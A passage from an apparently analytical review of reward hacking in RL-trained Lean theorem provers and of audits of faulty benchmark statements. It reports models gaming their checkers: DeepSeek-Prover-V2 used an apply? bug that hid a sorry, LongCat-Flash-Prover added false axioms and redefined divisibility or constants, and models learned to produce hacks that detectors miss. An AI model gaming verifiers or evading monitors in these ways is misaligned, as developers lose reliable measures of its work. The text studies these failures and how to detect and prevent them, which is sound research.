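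Even so, the share of such programs among the rewarded ones rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. On new exercises, the two groups of runs differed by only 0.2 points, and Zhang could rule out a loss of more than about 0.75. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, so training with the weak tests seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without introducing new ones. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger models.

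The shortcut probably spread in one experiment and not in the other because listing the trains works on every task, whereas each weak set of tests misses a different bug. On the exercise whose tests accepted the most wrong programs, Zhang found 55 of them, and all 55 were different. A coding model that passes one weak set of tests by accident can't learn much from it that would help with the next.

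If that is right, vacuous and weakened statements should affect a prover differently. Deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses works on any vacuous statement, so training can strengthen it as a general method. Each weakened statement has its own gap, such as a missing case or an answer of n = 0, so practice on one should help less with others. Practice on common translation mistakes, like whole-number division in exponents, would carry over to an intermediate degree.

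To persist, a general method must also earn reward on the faithful statements. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off too early. With "python", the model wrote code with an invented output, and its accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier.

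The outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and on how it related to real success. To measure the second, Egashira and colleagues took the outputs $y$ that contain a trigger $t$ and averaged the advantages $A^*$ that a correct verifier would have given them:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\bigr].$$

Common triggers with a negative $C$ led to collapse, and rare ones disappeared. Opening every proof with `exfalso` should have a strongly negative $C$ because it fails on most faithful statements, so it should disappear if it starts out rare. But a prover can choose its opening based on the statement. Using `exfalso` only when a hypothesis looks impossible loses almost no reward on faithful statements, so ordinary training does little to discourage it.

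Misformalized statements alone therefore seem unlikely to cause collapse. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that errors tend to do gradual or limited damage when they are tied to particular inputs and the model cannot trigger them. The exceptions are models that write their own statements, and pipeline exploits that work on any statement, like the one that caused the surge in the prover LongCat's pass rate.

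### Dropping, withholding and penalizing

If a detector flags suspicious proofs during training, the trainer can drop them from the group, keep them but withhold the reward, or give them a penalty of −1. The table gives the resulting GRPO advantages in two invented groups of 32. In the first, the statement is weakened, and Lean accepts four genuine proofs and two exploits. In the second, the statement is vacuous, and Lean accepts only two exploits.

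| Treatment of exploits | Weakened: genuine | Weakened: exploit | Weakened: failed | Vacuous: exploit | Vacuous: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.08 | +2.08 | −0.48 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| Drop | +2.55 | no signal | −0.39 | no signal | 0 |
| Reward 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward −1 | +2.19 | −2.48 | −0.15 | −3.87 | +0.26 |

For the weakened statement, GRPO without a detector rewards exploits and genuine proofs equally. Dropping the exploits or withholding their reward makes the vacuous statement harmless. Penalizing them teaches the model not to exploit that statement, but it also reinforces the 30 failed proofs, because they score higher than the exploits.

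Suppose instead that the detector catches only one of the two exploits of the vacuous statement. If the trainer drops that one, the advantage of the other rises from 3.87 to 5.48, because it is now the only success among the remaining 31 proofs. If the trainer penalises the caught exploit, its advantage is −4 and the missed exploit's is +4. Either way, training favours whatever let the missed exploit escape detection, so the model may learn to produce exploits that the detector misses.

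Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report this effect in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests, which is a pipeline exploit. They did ten runs of each setup, and most runs still ended in hacking when they penalized outputs flagged by a language-model judge or by a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations). With the language-model judge, the share of hacks that had an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge was more likely to miss these hacks.

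Simulated detectors that were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as these real ones, because their mistakes were random and the model had no pattern to learn. At 90% accuracy, the average reward was about 1.25 for an honest attempt and 0.8 for a hack.

In their comparison, no method removed the hacking completely without some loss of performance. Light penalties did not stop the hacking. Heavier ones worked better, but with the heaviest penalty, scaled to the detector's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. Dropping flagged outputs kept the model from changing its activations to fool the probe, but the model still found hacks that the probe had never recognized. Dropping outputs flagged by the language-model judge did not help.

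Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a detector. All the unmonitored runs on the hard set ended in hacking. On an easier set of the same size, 60% did, and the hacking started about 70 steps later on average. For provers, this is a reason to keep easy faithful statements, on which honest proofs earn steady reward. The solvability filter's upper limit removes easy vacuous statements, but it also removes these faithful ones.

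Another option is to replace the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals, as Egashira and colleagues did. Using the correct verifier on one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required it on every second step. The model usually kept its trigger word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Moya and colleagues prove that some outside information of this sort is necessary. The record of prompts, outputs and verdicts is the same whichever accepted outputs are hacks, so no method that uses only this record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct outputs. Their correction uses audits that label accepted outputs as correct or incorrect, and pushes the model away from the audited hacks in a direction chosen to keep the acceptance rate growing at the same pace. In the digit task, it raised correctness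 from 2.2% to 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited, and to 95.2% when a quarter were.

Auditing a quarter of all accepted proofs by hand would be a lot of work. But in theorem proving the fault is in the statement, so one good audit can cover every later proof of it, and repairing or removing the statement is usually better than checking the proofs. Zhang's results suggest doing this before training. The exercises on which the untrained model's wrong programs most often passed the weak tests were largely the ones that later gave the most reward to wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

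### Proofs by contradiction

An exploit detector can't rely on the presence of `exfalso` or `contradiction`, because sound proofs routinely use them. A penalty on these tactics would make the prover worse at ruling out impossible cases, and it could still find contradictions with other tactics.

A better test is to apply DeepSeek's hypothesis rejection to statements the prover has just solved, by running the same proof again with `False` as the conclusion. An ordinary proof by contradiction assumes the conclusion is false and derives a contradiction from that assumption and the hypotheses. It fails when rerun because that assumption is no longer available. A proof that splits into cases and rules one of them out also fails. The proof of `square_of_x` still works because it never used the conclusion.

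The test does go wrong on impossibility theorems. One way to state that the square root of 2 is irrational is

```
theorem no_ratio (a b : ℤ) (hb : b ≠ 0)
    (h : a ^ 2 = 2 * b ^ 2) : False
```

An impossibility theorem is supposed to show that its hypotheses contradict each other, so hypothesis rejection would discard it even when it is correctly formalized. Exempting statements whose conclusion is `False` would keep it, but would also let through a mistranslated impossibility theorem whose hypotheses conflict for an unintended reason, such as subtraction that stops at zero. Someone has to compare the statement with the original problem to tell these cases apart. Weakened statements also require this comparison, because their proofs may contain no contradiction.

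## 2025 and 2026: exploits of the checking pipeline

Pipeline exploits should be easier to catch than statement exploits. Catching a statement exploit requires judging what the formal statement means, whereas in a pipeline exploit the statement is sound and a strict enough program can establish that the prover never proved it. But the software that scores provers often skips checks. In May 2025 Lean users discovered that Lean's kernel had never checked some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs, and in March 2026 the developers of another prover reported that their model had learned to "prove" theorems by changing other parts of the file.

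### The fault in Lean 4.9.0

DeepSeek ran its proofs through Lean 4.9.0, which was then ten months old. According to Huajian Xin in Jiang's thread, the checking software for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 only read Lean's messages, and V2 probably used the same method. A proof counted if Lean reported no error and no `sorry`. This works as long as Lean reports every problem.

The day after the release, Wang Jingting noticed that the two PutnamBench proofs in Ren and colleagues' appendix both relied on `apply?`, a tactic for interactive use that searches Mathlib for lemmas that might help. If `apply?` finds only partial matches, it lists them and closes the goal with a hidden `sorry` so that the user can continue with the rest of the proof. Apart from this tactic, the two proofs seemed to establish nothing of substance.

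Lean normally warns about a hidden `sorry`, but in version 4.9.0 the warning could disappear if the proof also contained an expression with an undetermined universe level. (Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes like the set of all sets.) When this happened, Lean's front end, which translates the written text into core logic, also suppressed later errors and never passed the theorem to the kernel for checking. The build then finished without an error or warning.

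Pietro Monticone found a third false proof among the 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released. The problem, from the validation half, is to show that if n nonnegative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. The model tried to use the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, and stated it as a lemma:

$$\frac{x_1 + \dots + x_m}{m} \ge (x_1 \cdots x_m)^{1/m}.$$

But the model wrote the exponent 1/m with whole-number division, the same mistake that made `mathd_algebra_275` vacuous. For m = 2 the exponent is 0, so the lemma implies that any two nonnegative numbers have a mean of at least 1. This is false, so the lemma has no valid proof, and the model used `apply?` there.

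### The 13 extra PutnamBench problems

In the first version of their paper, Ren and colleagues presented the small model's technique as a "skill discovery". Without step-by-step reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large model had not, raising their combined total from 49 to 62. The small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which converts a cardinal number (the size of a possibly infinite set) into a natural number, and the researchers thought this helped with problems that need "nuanced manipulation of cardinal values".

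In a proof about whole numbers, converting a number to a cardinal and back achieves nothing mathematically, but it can introduce an undetermined universe level, which the fault also requires. Thomas Zhu reproduced the effect with one of the two printed proofs and suspected that the model's other uses of `Cardinal.toNat` were the same trick. Nobody could get the other printed proof to compile, apparently because the paper had garbled its indentation. DeepSeek did not publish the 13 proofs at the time, so outsiders could not count the false ones.

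The small model's scores already contained a hint of the exploit. On miniF2F, ProofNet, ProverBench and CombiBench, it did better when it reasoned in English first. But on PutnamBench, with 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 11 problems with reasoning and 23 without, compared with 9 and 11 when it had 32 attempts. A rare trick that worked only without reasoning would widen the gap in this way, because more attempts give it more chances to appear. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a tool for proof search in Lean, suggests that the small model beat the large one on these problems because it had learned to exploit `apply?`.

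### Reconstructing the fault

It took Lean users about two days to work this out, and several of their early explanations were wrong. Rute first described the case as an AI finding a subtle bug in Lean, possibly a "soundness bug". Patrick Massot objected that this term is reserved for faults in the kernel, which had worked correctly. He mostly blamed DeepSeek for not checking that the kernel had accepted the proofs. Zhu initially thought that the many suggestions from `apply?` had crowded out the warning, and that the universe level was a coincidence. Auguste Poiroux then found that all the messages were getting through, but Lean 4.9.0 never produced the warning. The next day Zhu reproduced the fault in Lean itself and took back much of the earlier argument.

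While testing the miniF2F proof in a newer version of Lean, Zhu found a separate bug that could make the command for listing axioms report that an unfinished theorem depended on none. That bug appeared around version 4.19.0, so DeepSeek's model could not have used it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues seem to confuse the two bugs when they say the `apply?` bug affected all versions before 4.20.0. The users who tested the `apply?` bug found it only in versions up to 4.12.0.

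The evidence that the model learned this exploit in training is stronger than it is for `mathd_algebra_275`. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used the same testing environment, and Xin had never seen `apply?` in its proofs. The false miniF2F proof also seems to date from training. Ren and colleagues collected their validation results during expert iteration, when a small prover proved the lemmas, and used the finished large model only on the remaining problems. According to their table, the large model solved only two of these, neither in the same category as the false proof. Since expert iteration trains on whatever Lean seems to accept, this proof and any others like it probably became training examples.

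This also bears on a dispute about the revised paper from the summer of 2025. In that version, DeepSeek acknowledged that the small model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, but said the large model did not show this behaviour. GasStationManager doubted this because DeepSeek had also withdrawn the false miniF2F proof and lowered a count in its table of the large model's results. If the small model wrote that proof during training, as seems likely, DeepSeek's statement could still be right.

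Rute was surprised that the model had not used `apply?` more, since the tactic could "solve" anything. Leni Aniva guessed that the model had not been trained for long enough. Another likely reason is that the exploit needs two unrelated ingredients in the same proof, and the model could solve most miniF2F problems with valid proofs.

The fault made little difference to the headline scores. The miniF2F test score did not change, because the false proof was in the validation half. The PutnamBench total fell from 49 to 47, the figure in the abstract of *Goedel-Prover-V2*, but only because George Tsoukalas had found two faulty formal statements.

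The small model still does this, because DeepSeek corrected the paper without changing the model. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces one of the model's attempts at a 1997 Putnam problem. The proof tries ordinary tactics and falls back on `apply?` when they fail. It passed a scan for the word `sorry`, but a list of its axioms revealed a hidden `sorry`, and the proof no longer compiled without the fallback. This variant is simpler than the 2025 cases because the theorem did reach Lean's environment.

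Other developers have had to allow for such faults. LeanTree bans `apply?` by default. *Prover Agent* (2025), which describes a system that combines several models, mentions another bug in a widely used Lean interface and reports a rerun of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B to get a reliable baseline.

### The LongCat-Flash-Prover run

Meituan, a Chinese technology company, trained a prover with 560 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (LongCat team, 2026) reports that the share of accepted proofs on the training statements surged around step 80. The reward depended on whether the file compiled and whether the text of the target theorem was unchanged. The model could edit everything else in the file, so that it could add the helper lemmas and definitions that long proofs often need.

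The team found nine kinds of exploit and illustrates them with a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. In this problem, S is a nonempty set of positive integers. Whenever n is in S, so is every positive divisor of

$$2025^n - 15^n.$$

The question is whether S must contain every positive integer. Some exploits leave the theorem unproved, for example by adding a false axiom or making Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem.

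Other exploits change what the theorem means. In one, the model adds its own definition of divisibility, under which every number divides every other. The text of the theorem stays the same, but its condition now puts every positive integer in S, so the proof is trivial. In another, the model changes a constant that the problem file defines separately, from 2025 to 15. The difference is then 0, which every positive integer divides.

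These exploits work because the text of a Lean statement doesn't determine its meaning by itself. Lean looks up each name and symbol in the surrounding file and its imports, so a model can add a definition that takes priority over the usual one, in effect misformalizing the problem itself. The kernel accepts the proof, which needs no unusual axiom, but the theorem it proves is weaker than the intended one. The model can also make the statement vacuous by adding a contradictory assumption that applies to the whole file. Unlike in `mathd_algebra_275`, the original file is still correct, so comparing the model's file with it can expose the change.

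Lean users had foreseen this ten months earlier in Jiang's thread, where Deming Xu redefined the square root so that Lean accepted a proof that √2 = 2.

To repair the reward, the LongCat team wrote a parser that compares the structure of the whole file with the original problem and rejects the known exploits. They went back to step 80 and resumed training. They then tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training statements:

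| Checks passed | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Theorem's text is also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Parser also finds no exploit | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

With the old reward, 713 of the 999 accepted proofs (71%) contained an exploit. The model trained with the repaired reward got fewer proofs past the old checks but many more past the new one. In Moya and colleagues' terms, the old reward led to a higher acceptance rate $p$ but also a much higher hacked share $q$. The check on the theorem's text rejected only 4 proofs from the hacking model, presumably because that check was already part of the old reward and the model had learned to satisfy it.

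The repair did not completely stop the model from attempting exploits. The parser rejected 203 proofs from the repaired run that the old checks would have accepted, or 29% of the 702. That run had started from step 80, when the exploits were already spreading.

The team gives no such breakdown for step 80, so the number of real proofs may have fallen under the old reward or just failed to grow. The parser may also reject some sound proofs because they contain suspicious but harmless additions. Still, the surge is the clearest case so far of a prover's success rate rising through exploits. It also fits the expectation that an exploit that works on almost any statement will spread quickly. By contrast, DeepSeek's model used an exploit that needed an odd combination of ingredients, and it appeared in only one of the 439 released miniF2F proofs.

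### What each check catches

The usual precautions each cover a different gap. The table shows what each would catch if used alone:

| Flaw | Build without errors | Kernel re-check | List of axioms | Comparison with trusted statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem never reached the kernel (Lean 4.9.0) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Code that adds a theorem without kernel checking | No | Yes | No | No |
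| Extra axiom or hidden `sorry` | No | No | Yes | No |
| Changed definition or symbol | No | No | No | Yes |
| Trusted statement misformalized from the start | No | No | No | No |

A kernel re-check, for which lean4checker is the standard tool, exports the theorems from a compiled file and runs them through the kernel again. As Rute explained in a summary for DeepSeek, it would have missed the `apply?` proofs, because the false theorem was never in the compiled file and everything else there was fine. Listing the theorem's axioms would have exposed them, because the command would have failed with a message that no such theorem existed, rather than showing a `sorry`.

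A comparison with a trusted file catches this more directly, because it checks for a particular theorem. Kim Morrison showed that Rob Lewis's program for grading Lean homework rejected DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof. GasStationManager adapted a similar tool, SafeVerify, to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it overnight on all the released miniF2F proofs. SafeVerify rejected the same proof and accepted the others, although checking one of them required a computer with more memory.

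The comparison has to cover more than the text. SafeVerify compares the theorems after Lean has translated them into its core logic, and it rejected Xu's proof that √2 = 2 because the square root had become a different function. The tool also has to compare the definitions the theorem uses. Otherwise, a constant changed from 2025 to 15 would pass, because its name is the same in both files.

Comparator, the Lean community's newer tool, combines such a comparison with a strict list of permitted axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator does not address faults like the one with `apply?`. This seems too pessimistic, since any tool that looks for the trusted theorem in the compiled file should detect that the theorem is missing, as SafeVerify did.

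Comparator also runs the build in a sandbox. Lean code can issue commands to the operating system, and Xu pointed out that a prover could in principle use them to tamper with the program that checks its proofs. Zhu thought this very unlikely because the training data contained no examples of it. Alex Meiburg replied that the lack of examples was not very reassuring when models have read so much other code, and Zhu agreed. Nobody in the thread had seen a prover tamper with its checker.

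In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, about a flaw in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. One function for handling text gave different results in Lean's logic and in compiled code. An optional tactic lets proofs rely on compiled code, so a proof could combine the two results to derive a contradiction. Lean's editor then marked a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The proof's axiom list showed that it depended on compiled code, so a strict check would have rejected it. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code, not in the output of a prover in training.

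Updating Lean fixes known faults, but it can break old proofs. When a user posting as RexWang moved DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs to Lean 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because Mathlib had renamed theorems. Strict checks also add time to every proof. GasStationManager still recommended the safest possible check during training, because repairing a prover afterwards would take more work. The LongCat team noticed its problem early and had to repeat only about 20 steps.

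### Errors in the trusted statement

Like the proof of `square_of_x`, DeepSeek's proof of `mathd_algebra_275` would pass all of these checks, because the misformalization is in the trusted file. If a prover instead corrected the wrong exponent and proved the intended theorem, a strict comparison would reject the proof for changing the statement.

In one of its search modes, LongCat-Flash-Prover can answer that a theorem is unprovable. This option gives the model an honest response to a false statement, but doesn't help with a vacuous one, which is provable.

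The LongCat team checked its machine-translated training statements against the English originals by having two language models vote on whether they matched. But in a later step the team treats the statements that passed as "inherently correct and verifiable", and it does not report how many of them were unfaithful. The 499 proofs that passed the parser therefore prove the formal statements, but an unknown number of them may exploit mistakes in the translation.

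## How far wrong statements change success rates: the audits of 2025 and 2026

Wrong statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Vacuous and weakened statements are easy to prove and false ones are impossible to prove, so the number of errors in a benchmark does not show whether its scores are too high or too low. In 2025 and 2026 several groups audited the common benchmarks, and some also repaired the statements and reran provers on them.

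### A formula for the reported score

Let $v$ be the share of problems that are vacuous or weakened and $f$ the share that are false. Suppose a prover solves the faithful problems at rate $p$ and the vacuous or weakened ones at rate $q$. It solves none of the false ones, so its reported rate is

$$R = (1 - v - f)\,p + vq.$$

The difference between this and the rate on faithful problems is

$$R - p = v(q - p) - fp.$$

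The first term is the gain from easy problems and the second is the loss from impossible ones. The reported rate overstates $p$ when the gain is larger, which happens exactly when

$$\frac{v}{v+f} > \frac{p}{q}.$$

The left side is the share of errors that make a problem easier. Suppose 10% of a benchmark is vacuous or weakened and 5% is false, so this share is 2/3. A weak prover that solves 30% of the faithful problems and 90% of the vacuous or weakened ones scores 34.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. A strong prover with rates of 80% and 95% scores 77.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. The same benchmark can therefore overstate a weak prover's success rate and understate a strong one's. Here, the gap between the two shrinks from 50 points to 43.

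Repairing the benchmark measures something slightly different from $p$, because the repaired problems may be harder than the rest. If the prover solves the repaired versions of the easy problems at rate $q'$ and those of the false problems at rate $r$, then repair changes its score by

$$fr - v(q - q').$$

A score can therefore be close to $p$ and still fall a long way after repair.

### Bounds for ProverBench

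DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 59.1% of ProverBench, or about 192 of 325 problems. Roughly a third of the problems contain an axiom, and Rute warned the day after the release that the model might have "solved" some of them from contradictory axioms. If all of these problems, about 108, had contradictory axioms, the model's success rate on the other 217 would be between 39% (84 problems, if it solved all 108) and 88% (192 problems, if it solved none of them).

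These figures are bounds under that assumption, not estimates. The assumption is too pessimistic, since some of the axioms are harmless. The prover could not have solved any false problems among the 217, so its rate on the faithful ones would be higher than these figures.

A prover can also solve a problem as intended when the axioms are contradictory. In the problem about the linear map T, the intended solution writes (x, y) as x(1, 0) + y(0, 1) and applies the two conditions, which still works when the conditions are axioms. Only an exploit could succeed on `mathd_algebra_275`, but a prover can solve the problem about T with or without one, so one has to read the proof to know whether it used an exploit. DeepSeek had not released its ProverBench proofs when Rute asked the company to recheck them in May 2025.

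Ren and colleagues also tested STP on ProverBench, where it solved 36.3%, or about 118 problems. If those included all 108 of the supposedly contradictory problems, STP solved only about 10 of the other 217, which seems unlikely given that it solved 65.0% of miniF2F. So if there really were 108 contradictory problems, STP probably left many of them unsolved. DeepSeek's stronger model may have been better at finding the contradictions, so STP's result doesn't narrow the bounds on that model's score by much.

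### miniF2F before and after repair

The best measurements are for miniF2F. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh compared all 488 Lean statements with the English ones and found discrepancies in more than half. They corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen had been unprovable, 88 were "simplified", and 81 were "excessively simplified", meaning that the goal was significantly altered. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one simplification of an olympiad problem in which the solver must find f(4, 1981) for a function defined by recursion. The Lean version requires only a formula relating f(4, y + 1) to f(4, y).

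Ospanov and colleagues released two repaired versions of the benchmark. In the first, the English and Lean statements match, and any Lean statement that used to include the answer still does. The second restores the original competition problems, so the prover may also have to find the answer or pick it from several choices. The first is the fairer comparison for scores like DeepSeek's, because those scores didn't involve that extra task.

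Five provers each made 32 attempts per problem. Every score was 5 to 10 points lower on the matching version, in both the test and validation halves. The table shows how many test problems each prover solved before and after repair. The last two columns are calculated from the reported percentages, assuming that the groups of errors do not overlap.

| Prover | Simplified (40) | Excessively simplified (45) | Unprovable (13) | Other (146) | All (244) |
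|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 29 → 23 | 21 → 10 | 0 → 4 | 72 → 63 | 122 → 100 |
| Goedel-Prover | 30 → 24 | 33 → 13 | 0 → 4 | 79 → 77 | 142 → 118 |
| Kimina-Prover (7B) | 31 → 25 | 33 → 24 | 0 → 5 | 95 → 90 | 159 → 144 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | 36 → 29 | 37 → 27 | 0 → 5 | 106 → 105 | 179 → 166 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 37 → 33 | 42 → 36 | 0 → 8 | 121 → 104 | 200 → 181 |

After repair, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lost 17 of the simplified problems and gained 5 of the formerly unprovable ones. Before repair, its score was 73.4%, less than a point above its 72.6% on the "other" problems, because the simplified problems raised the score and the unprovable ones lowered it by nearly the same amount. The score fell after repair mainly because the simplified problems are harder than average in their full form.

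The errors had less net effect on the strongest prover. Goedel-Prover-V2 lost only 10 of the simplified problems, because it could often prove the full version too, and it gained 8 of the unprovable ones. Most of its drop came from the "other" column, where it lost 17. That is unlikely to be chance, since DeepSeek's 7B model varies by only one or two problems between runs with 32 attempts. Many of the corrections fall outside the three groups of errors, and some may have made problems harder. Or the prover may have seen the old statements in training and done worse when the wording changed. Ospanov and colleagues suspect something similar of the autoformalizers they tested, two of which did worse on the corrected problems.

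These results also bear on Rute's guess that miniF2F contained more false statements than vacuous ones, so that repair might raise DeepSeek's score. The guess about false and vacuous statements may be right, but weakened ones outnumber the false ones by far, and the net effect of repair was a lower score. (Ospanov and colleagues started from the original miniF2F, whereas DeepSeek used Kimina's revision, so the numbers may not carry over exactly.)

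The drop does not measure exploits learned in training, since a prover that solves a weakened problem may simply have proved the Lean statement as written, in the most natural way. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lost about half as many problems as Goedel-Prover, which learned by imitating accepted proofs. One might expect it to lose more if reinforcement learning had made provers depend on wrong statements. Repairing the statements changed the five provers' scores on the test half but not their order.

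### When the system also translates the problem

The inflation can be much larger when a system starts from the English problem. Ospanov and colleagues had Kimina's autoformalizer translate the test problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 prove the translations. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original problems. Lean experts then compared the theorems with the problems and gave no credit for excessively simplified ones, which lowered the figure to 49.2%. With the repaired problems in matching form, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%. The autoformalizer and prover were the same, so flawed problem texts probably caused most of the original gap.

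igorrivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, reports a similar gap for Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic, on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's analysis textbook. Aristotle produced an accepted proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formalizations were right. One problem says that the weights 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can weigh any whole number of units in exactly one way, using both pans of a balance. Aristotle proved that there is a way and left out that there is only one. In other cases it proved useful lemmas but never stated the main theorem. The figures come from the developer of a competing system, but they agree with Ospanov and colleagues' finding that accepted proofs are a poor measure of success when the system writes the statement.

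Language-model judges do not reliably close this gap. When Herald's translation model had one attempt per test problem, the automated judge accepted 49.6% of its translations and Lean experts accepted 55.3%. With 128 attempts, the judge's figure rose to 97.5%, but the experts' rose only to 62.7%. The comparison is not exact, because the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled, but it supports the concern about giving a model many chances to satisfy a fallible judge.

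### ProofNet

ProofNet has more errors that lower scores. *Ground False* audited 367 of its formal statements and found 104 (28%) to be mathematically false and another 100 (27%) to be unfaithful in other ways. The false statements limit any prover's score on those 367 to 72%.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 37.1% on the test half of ProofNet. If that half has the same mix of errors, the formula gives a success rate on faithful problems between 22% and 84%, depending on how many of the unfaithful but not false statements the model solved. The score overstates that rate only if the model solved more than three quarters of those statements. That seems unlikely, since some of them are presumably harder than the originals, so 37.1% is probably an underestimate.

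*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced ProofNet#, a repaired version of ProofNet. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that repairing the weakened statements lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested, but give no figures. Repairing false statements should raise pass rates. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this separately on 20 unprovable problems from four datasets. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of the problems as written, but solved 3 and 2, respectively, after correction.

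So few successes suggest that each false statement lowers a prover's score by less than its average success rate would imply, at least on these datasets. On miniF2F, by comparison, the same DeepSeek model solved 5 of the 13 repaired problems. Correcting the statements in the 20-problem experiment could only raise scores, because none of the originals could be proved, so the experiment does not show the net effect of errors on a whole benchmark.

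An easier remedy for false statements is to change the task. In a forum discussion of the ProofNet corrections in November 2024, Rute suggested that the benchmark's task should have been to prove *or disprove* each theorem, as it is in AlphaProof's training.

*Ground False* applies the same audit to six other benchmarks, where between 4.8% and 60.0% of the statements were unfaithful. Such counts depend partly on how strict the auditor is. For example, one miniF2F problem defines an operation a∗b = aᵇ + bᵃ, and the task is to prove that 2∗6 = 100. Harmonic's edition just states that 2⁶ + 6² = 100. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reasonably count this as a weaker translation, but a short calculation proves either version, so the change hardly affects a score.

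### What the automatic checkers found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also ran automatic checkers on 13 releases of five benchmarks. When a checker finds a suspicious expression such as a / b, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is not 0, and reports the expression if it cannot. Other checkers search for counterexamples or try to derive `False` from the hypotheses.

The audit produced 4,833 findings across releases containing 10,318 problems in total, and 398 of the findings came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. These are not counts of bad problems, because one problem can have several findings and seven of the releases are versions of miniF2F. Most findings are only warnings about operations like division or subtraction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 42 were real issues.

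Of the 398 certified defects, 199 are axioms in ProverBench. Only about 108 problems contain these axioms, because some problems, like the one about T, have two. The check flags every added axiom, including harmless ones. Without the 199 axioms, the certified defects come to less than 2% of the 10,318 problems.

The checkers miss most errors, so that is not reassuring. They certified only 5 defects in the original ProofNet, all counterexamples, while *Ground False* reports 104 false statements in nearly the same set. A checker that tries small numbers and simple tactics will miss a false claim about infinite groups, for example. The certified defects are therefore more useful as a list of statements to fix than as a measure of the error rate.

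The checkers also found certified defects in both repaired versions of miniF2F, with three counterexamples in each. This conflicts with the work of Ospanov and colleagues, who wrote a formal proof of every statement, because no statement can have both a proof and a counterexample. Either the two groups used different snapshots or one of the results is wrong. A proof of every statement rules out false statements but not vacuous ones, which can also be proved.

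### ProofGate

Yang and colleagues audited the proofs that developers had released rather than rerunning the provers. All 635 proofs from DeepSeek and Kimina passed the kernel and axiom check when it allowed proofs that rely on compiled code. Under a stricter rule, 11 of Kimina's 197 proofs failed because they used `native_decide`, which relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. These 11 proofs may well be right, but without them Kimina-Prover's score would be 76.2% rather than 80.7%. The choice of checking rule can therefore change a score about as much as some repairs to statements do.

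All 438 DeepSeek proofs also passed the strict rule, but the one proof known to be faulty was probably not among them. Ren and colleagues reported 222 solved validation problems and 217 solved test problems, or 439 in total. DeepSeek later withdrew the false validation proof that had used `apply?`, which would leave 438. The matching count suggests, but does not prove, that this was the missing file. If it was, the result means that the other 438 proofs are valid, as GasStationManager had already found.

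ProofGate also reports that its text-similarity model, SBERT, flagged 15.2% of statements as mismatched, but this figure is much less certain. Yang and colleagues point out that it is within 1.2 points of the rate experts found in another project, ReForm.

Agreement between the two totals is weak support, because the score could flag the right number of statements but the wrong ones. If the experts and SBERT each flagged 15% of the statements independently, both would flag only about 2% of them, and 85% of SBERT's flags would be mistaken. A measure of general similarity could also easily miss the errors that matter, which are often tiny in the text. For example, the faulty and correct versions of `mathd_algebra_275` differ only in the type of one exponent.

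A better test would compare the score with human judgments one statement at a time. ProofNetVerif, a dataset released with ProofNet#, would allow this. It contains 3,752 machine translations with human labels, and only 1,142 of them match their problems.

An accurate mismatch rate would still not measure how much the score was inflated, because a mismatched statement can be harder than the original. Any errors in the statements DeepSeek solved must have left them provable, because its proofs were accepted.

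### How much of the success is exploitation?

Almost all of the measured inflation comes from weakened statements or from systems that wrote their own statements. Nobody has measured how much of a published score depends on vacuous statements. Only wide bounds are available for ProverBench, and the errors in ProofNet have probably lowered scores more than they raised them.

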